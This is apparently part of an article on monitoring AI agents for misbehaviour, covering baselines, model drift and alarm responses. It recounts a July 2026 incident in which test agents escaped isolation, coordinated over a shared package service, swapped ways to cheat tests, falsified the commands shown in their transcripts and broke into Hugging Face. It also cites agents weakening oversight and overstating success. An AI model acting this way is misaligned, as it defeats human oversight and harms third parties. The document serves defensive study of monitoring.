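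That is at most one moderate alarm in 10,000 runs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports much higher rates of misbehaviour in a public collection of coding sessions. Language-model judges found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8%. The two sources cover different agents and use different definitions. OpenAI's number could also be low because its monitor missed a lot, since a count of alarms does not measure recall.

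At a base rate of 1.9%, about 36% of alarms from a detector with TraceAegis's recall and false positive rate would be real, compared with 0.3% at the base rate of 1 in 10,000 used earlier.

### What tool-call statistics miss

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tested how well simple statistics could identify misbehaving agents in 656 runs by agents based on three Claude models. The detector learned the usual number, order and variety of tool calls from clean runs, then flagged runs that departed from this pattern. It had no access to the models' reasoning.

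On well-defined tasks, the detector's precision was 100%. On vague tasks the method failed, and about 30% of misaligned runs looked completely normal until Datadog compared their outputs. The method probably failed on these tasks because a vague request, such as "improve this report", allows many reasonable sequences of calls.

The results come from a summary of a talk at Datadog's own conference, and Datadog does not appear to have published a full write-up. The summary omits the recall on well-defined tasks and the number of alarms. A detector that raised only one alarm, correctly, would also have a precision of 100%. Even with 20 alarms, all correct, the true precision could be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence). Datadog (2026) advertises a product that uses behavioural anomaly analysis to block attacks on agents, so the company has a commercial interest in the result, which makes the failures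 it reports more credible.

Comparing outputs would catch the €80 refund but would miss bad behaviour that leads to a good result. Braintrust's *Behavior scoring vs output scoring for coding agents* (2026), another test by a vendor, describes an agent that fixed a bug but ran a search command its instructions prohibited. Across several versions of the agent, the share of runs that obeyed the rule ranged from 60% to 100%, while the share that passed their software tests stayed between 70% and 77%. However, seven of the first nine violations that an early behaviour check reported were false.

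### What changes an agent's baseline

An agent's baseline can go out of date when its model, prompt or tools change, or when it gets new users or new types of task. For example, if a new prompt requires the refund agent to confirm every amount with the customer, it will send an extra message before each refund. If the shop starts serving business customers, larger refunds may become normal.

A company usually knows when it has changed a prompt, but it may not know when its model has changed. Many agents use a model that runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can update it without telling anyone or changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations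 had reversed by the second test.

A model may change even when its name includes a version date. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measures how strongly an evaluating model influences an agent that adapts to its feedback. With a dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator, this influence averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly 0 in all eight repeat runs in June. The paper attributes the change to a silent update, but a fault in the experiment, such as replies that its software could not read, could also produce a zero in every run.

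A single pair of outputs is even weaker evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which a database function passed every check with Claude Sonnet 4, then failed a safety check the next day. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so this could have happened without an update.

Known upgrades can also change an agent's tool calls in unexpected ways. Ronacher (2026) found in *Better Models* that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, unlike older Claude models, sometimes added invented fields to the edit commands of Pi, a coding agent. The edits were usually correct, but Pi rejected the commands and prompted the model to try again. After such an upgrade, a detector would find more repeated edits even if the agent were no more likely to misbehave and the same state machine fitted its runs.

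Small changes to tools have similar effects. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) examines how seemingly harmless changes, such as new parameter names and reworded descriptions, can make a model choose the wrong tool or arguments. On one benchmark, adding a repair step raised a model's score from 0.635 to 0.845 without retraining.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple way to measure the effect of an update. An engineer runs a fixed set of requests through both versions and records the outcome of each, such as answering, refusing or handing the case to a person. The drift is the share of requests whose outcome differs:

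*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* produces for request *x*. If 90 of 1,000 outcomes differ, *D* is 9%. Some of these differences may be random. A study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, also reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument*, found that repeated runs of the same version gave different results in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. If the old agent's outcomes differ between runs 7% of the time, a *D* of 9% is weak evidence of a change, so the engineer should run the old version twice to get a baseline. The measure also misses changes within an outcome, because refunds of €68 and €80 both count as "refund".

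*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends suspending the agent when its model version changes. The operator then discards the old baseline and recent traces, builds a new baseline from validation runs and recalculates the threshold before the agent returns to work. This is safer than trusting an old baseline, but it takes the agent out of service and doesn't help with updates the operator doesn't know about. Repeating the fixed set of requests every day could reveal some of these updates.

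A company can also compare a new version with the old one on live requests. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a tool for this. If the new version handled only a small share of requests at first, engineers could collect runs for its baseline while the old version handled the rest.

### One baseline per task or per agent

Suppose the customer-service agent handles equal numbers of address changes and refund disputes. Address changes average 4 tool calls with a standard deviation of 1, and disputes average 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The table shows how two baselines would score an address change that took 20 calls.

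| Baseline | Mean calls | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the agent's runs | 12 | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| Address changes only | 4 | 1 | 16 |

A single baseline for the agent makes this run look ordinary, and it can also create patterns unrelated to behaviour. *Four Takeaways from 413K Agent Traces* reports that failed runs by coding agents were longer and had more commands than successful ones. Hard tasks lead to long runs whether or not the agent succeeds, so the difference mostly reflected which tasks were hard, and a detector that flagged long runs would flag hard tasks.

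The drawback of separate baselines is that each one has less data. If 1,000 normal runs cover 50 tasks equally, each task has only 20. Under the conformal method from the previous section, the lowest possible false positive limit is about 0.1% with 1,000 runs and about 4.8% with 20.

A single run can also distort a small baseline. *AlphaDiana* (2026) found that one long run could account for an agent's apparently heavy use of a tool. Suppose 19 runs each contain 10 calls, one of them a search, and a twentieth contains 500 calls, 400 of them searches. Searches then make up 61% of all calls, but only 10% of calls in a typical run. Averaging the share from each run gives 13.5%, which is much closer to the typical figure.

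A reasonable compromise is to group similar tasks and use the agent's overall baseline for tasks too new or rare to have their own. Vague tasks will remain difficult because two requests in the same group may require very different work.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Some anomalies involve many runs at once. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in an environment designed to isolate the agents. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to July 11–13.

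METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research found in the records. Roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate through a shared service that supplied software packages. They used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

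On the first evening, agents mostly posted questions and requests. Later they mainly shared information, much of it about cheating on the test, and started large joint projects. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

The total averages about 58 messages and files per agent over five days. A detector that counted each agent's requests to the package service might have treated this as ordinary use. Counting the supposedly isolated agents that wrote to and read from the same place would have been more informative, because the expected number was zero.

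Still, the anomaly was visible in individual traces. One agent expressed amazement in its private reasoning at finding a message board and other agents, so a judge with access to that reasoning might have caught the anomaly. But a reader commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* raised the concern that in future cases no single transcript will make the coordination obvious.

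A detector that learned its baseline from earlier training runs could have treated the agents' messages to each other as normal, because, according to OpenAI, agents had been leaving such messages in those runs since May. A separate baseline for each task might not have helped. Of the 898 test tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The baseline for such a task might consist largely of runs in which agents looked for a way around the task.

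The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, but their data lacked some of the communication. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had also made the record show a different command from the one that ran, though only in small tests. Protecting stored logs from later edits would not prevent this, because the entries were false from the start. A separate recording made outside the agent, like the system-call records described earlier, could expose the mismatch.

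Reading the transcripts was a large job. The investigators delegated much of it to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

Several detectors did raise alarms, as the reports by OpenAI and Hugging Face show.

| Date in 2026 | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's security tool detected suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to a test run but decided not to stop the run |
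| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after the package service failed | Staff found that agents had compromised the service and took it offline. Tests resumed on July 7 |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face's anomaly detector flagged the break-in | Hugging Face removed the intruders' access |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to the break-in the next day |

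Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening. The July 19 alarm came six days after the break-in ended and concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. METR's investigation does not show how well the detectors worked, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its scope, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

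Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its detector found a break-in by using a language model to sort through security data and looking for connections between alarms. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the task because the records contained attack commands, so it switched to an open model on its own computers. Operators who plan to use a language model as a judge should check in advance that it will process such records.

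OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring with small detectors that read a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to slower, more capable AI investigators. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

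OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, so the replay has the same weakness as a threshold chosen with hindsight. The live system provided better evidence in September, when it raised an alarm within 15 minutes of a model reaching the internet during training. A person began to review it three minutes later. But one detection is not enough to estimate recall, and neither account includes a false positive rate. A capable agent may also evade detection by keeping its behaviour within the normal range.

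### Choosing a response

The right response to an alarm depends on how often alarms are false and how much harm the operator can still prevent.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Risk if the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Almost none | The agent continues |
| Ask a person | Staff time, and a delay if the agent waits | The agent may continue until somebody answers |
| Pause the agent | Lost working time | Harm may already have occurred |
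| Roll back | Loss of correct work | Some actions are irreversible |

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *h* the harm from a real anomaly, *q* the share of that harm that a pause would still prevent, and *c* the cost of a pause. Pausing is worthwhile on average if

*pqh* > *c*

Suppose a pause costs the shop €5 and a wrong refund costs it €100. If the alarm comes before the refund, pausing makes sense when more than 5% of alarms are real. If the alarm comes so late that the shop can recover only half the money, more than 10% must be real. If the money is gone, a pause can only prevent the next mistake. For an agent that could do €100,000 of damage, pausing in time would be worthwhile even if only 1 alarm in 10,000 were real.

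This calculation supports automatic pauses for dangerous agents, but people can't review an unlimited number of alarms. At five minutes each, staff would need 278 hours to review the 3,330 false alarms calculated earlier for 100,000 runs of the clinic's agent. A second automatic check could reduce their workload, but it costs money. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

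Operators also have to decide what to do when an alarm is unclear. On June 27, OpenAI's staff let the run continue after tracing the suspicious activity to it. Under the company's new rule for serious alarms, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on stopping tests automatically if nobody responds. The rule will cause more unnecessary pauses, but a paused test usually does less harm than a break-in. Hugging Face, where the intruders spread through several systems over a weekend, has changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

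Even a fast alarm may be too late for actions that nobody can undo. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an optional mode in which another model reviews tool calls that need special permissions before they run. The reviewer can block a call or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary tests on records from the July incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Only the reviewed calls have to wait, so an operator could combine this mode with asynchronous monitoring of everything else.

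Rolling back an agent's actions works best when they affect only files or databases that the company controls. Restoring the agents' earlier state would not have repaired the damage at Hugging Face, which had to replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the compromised machines.
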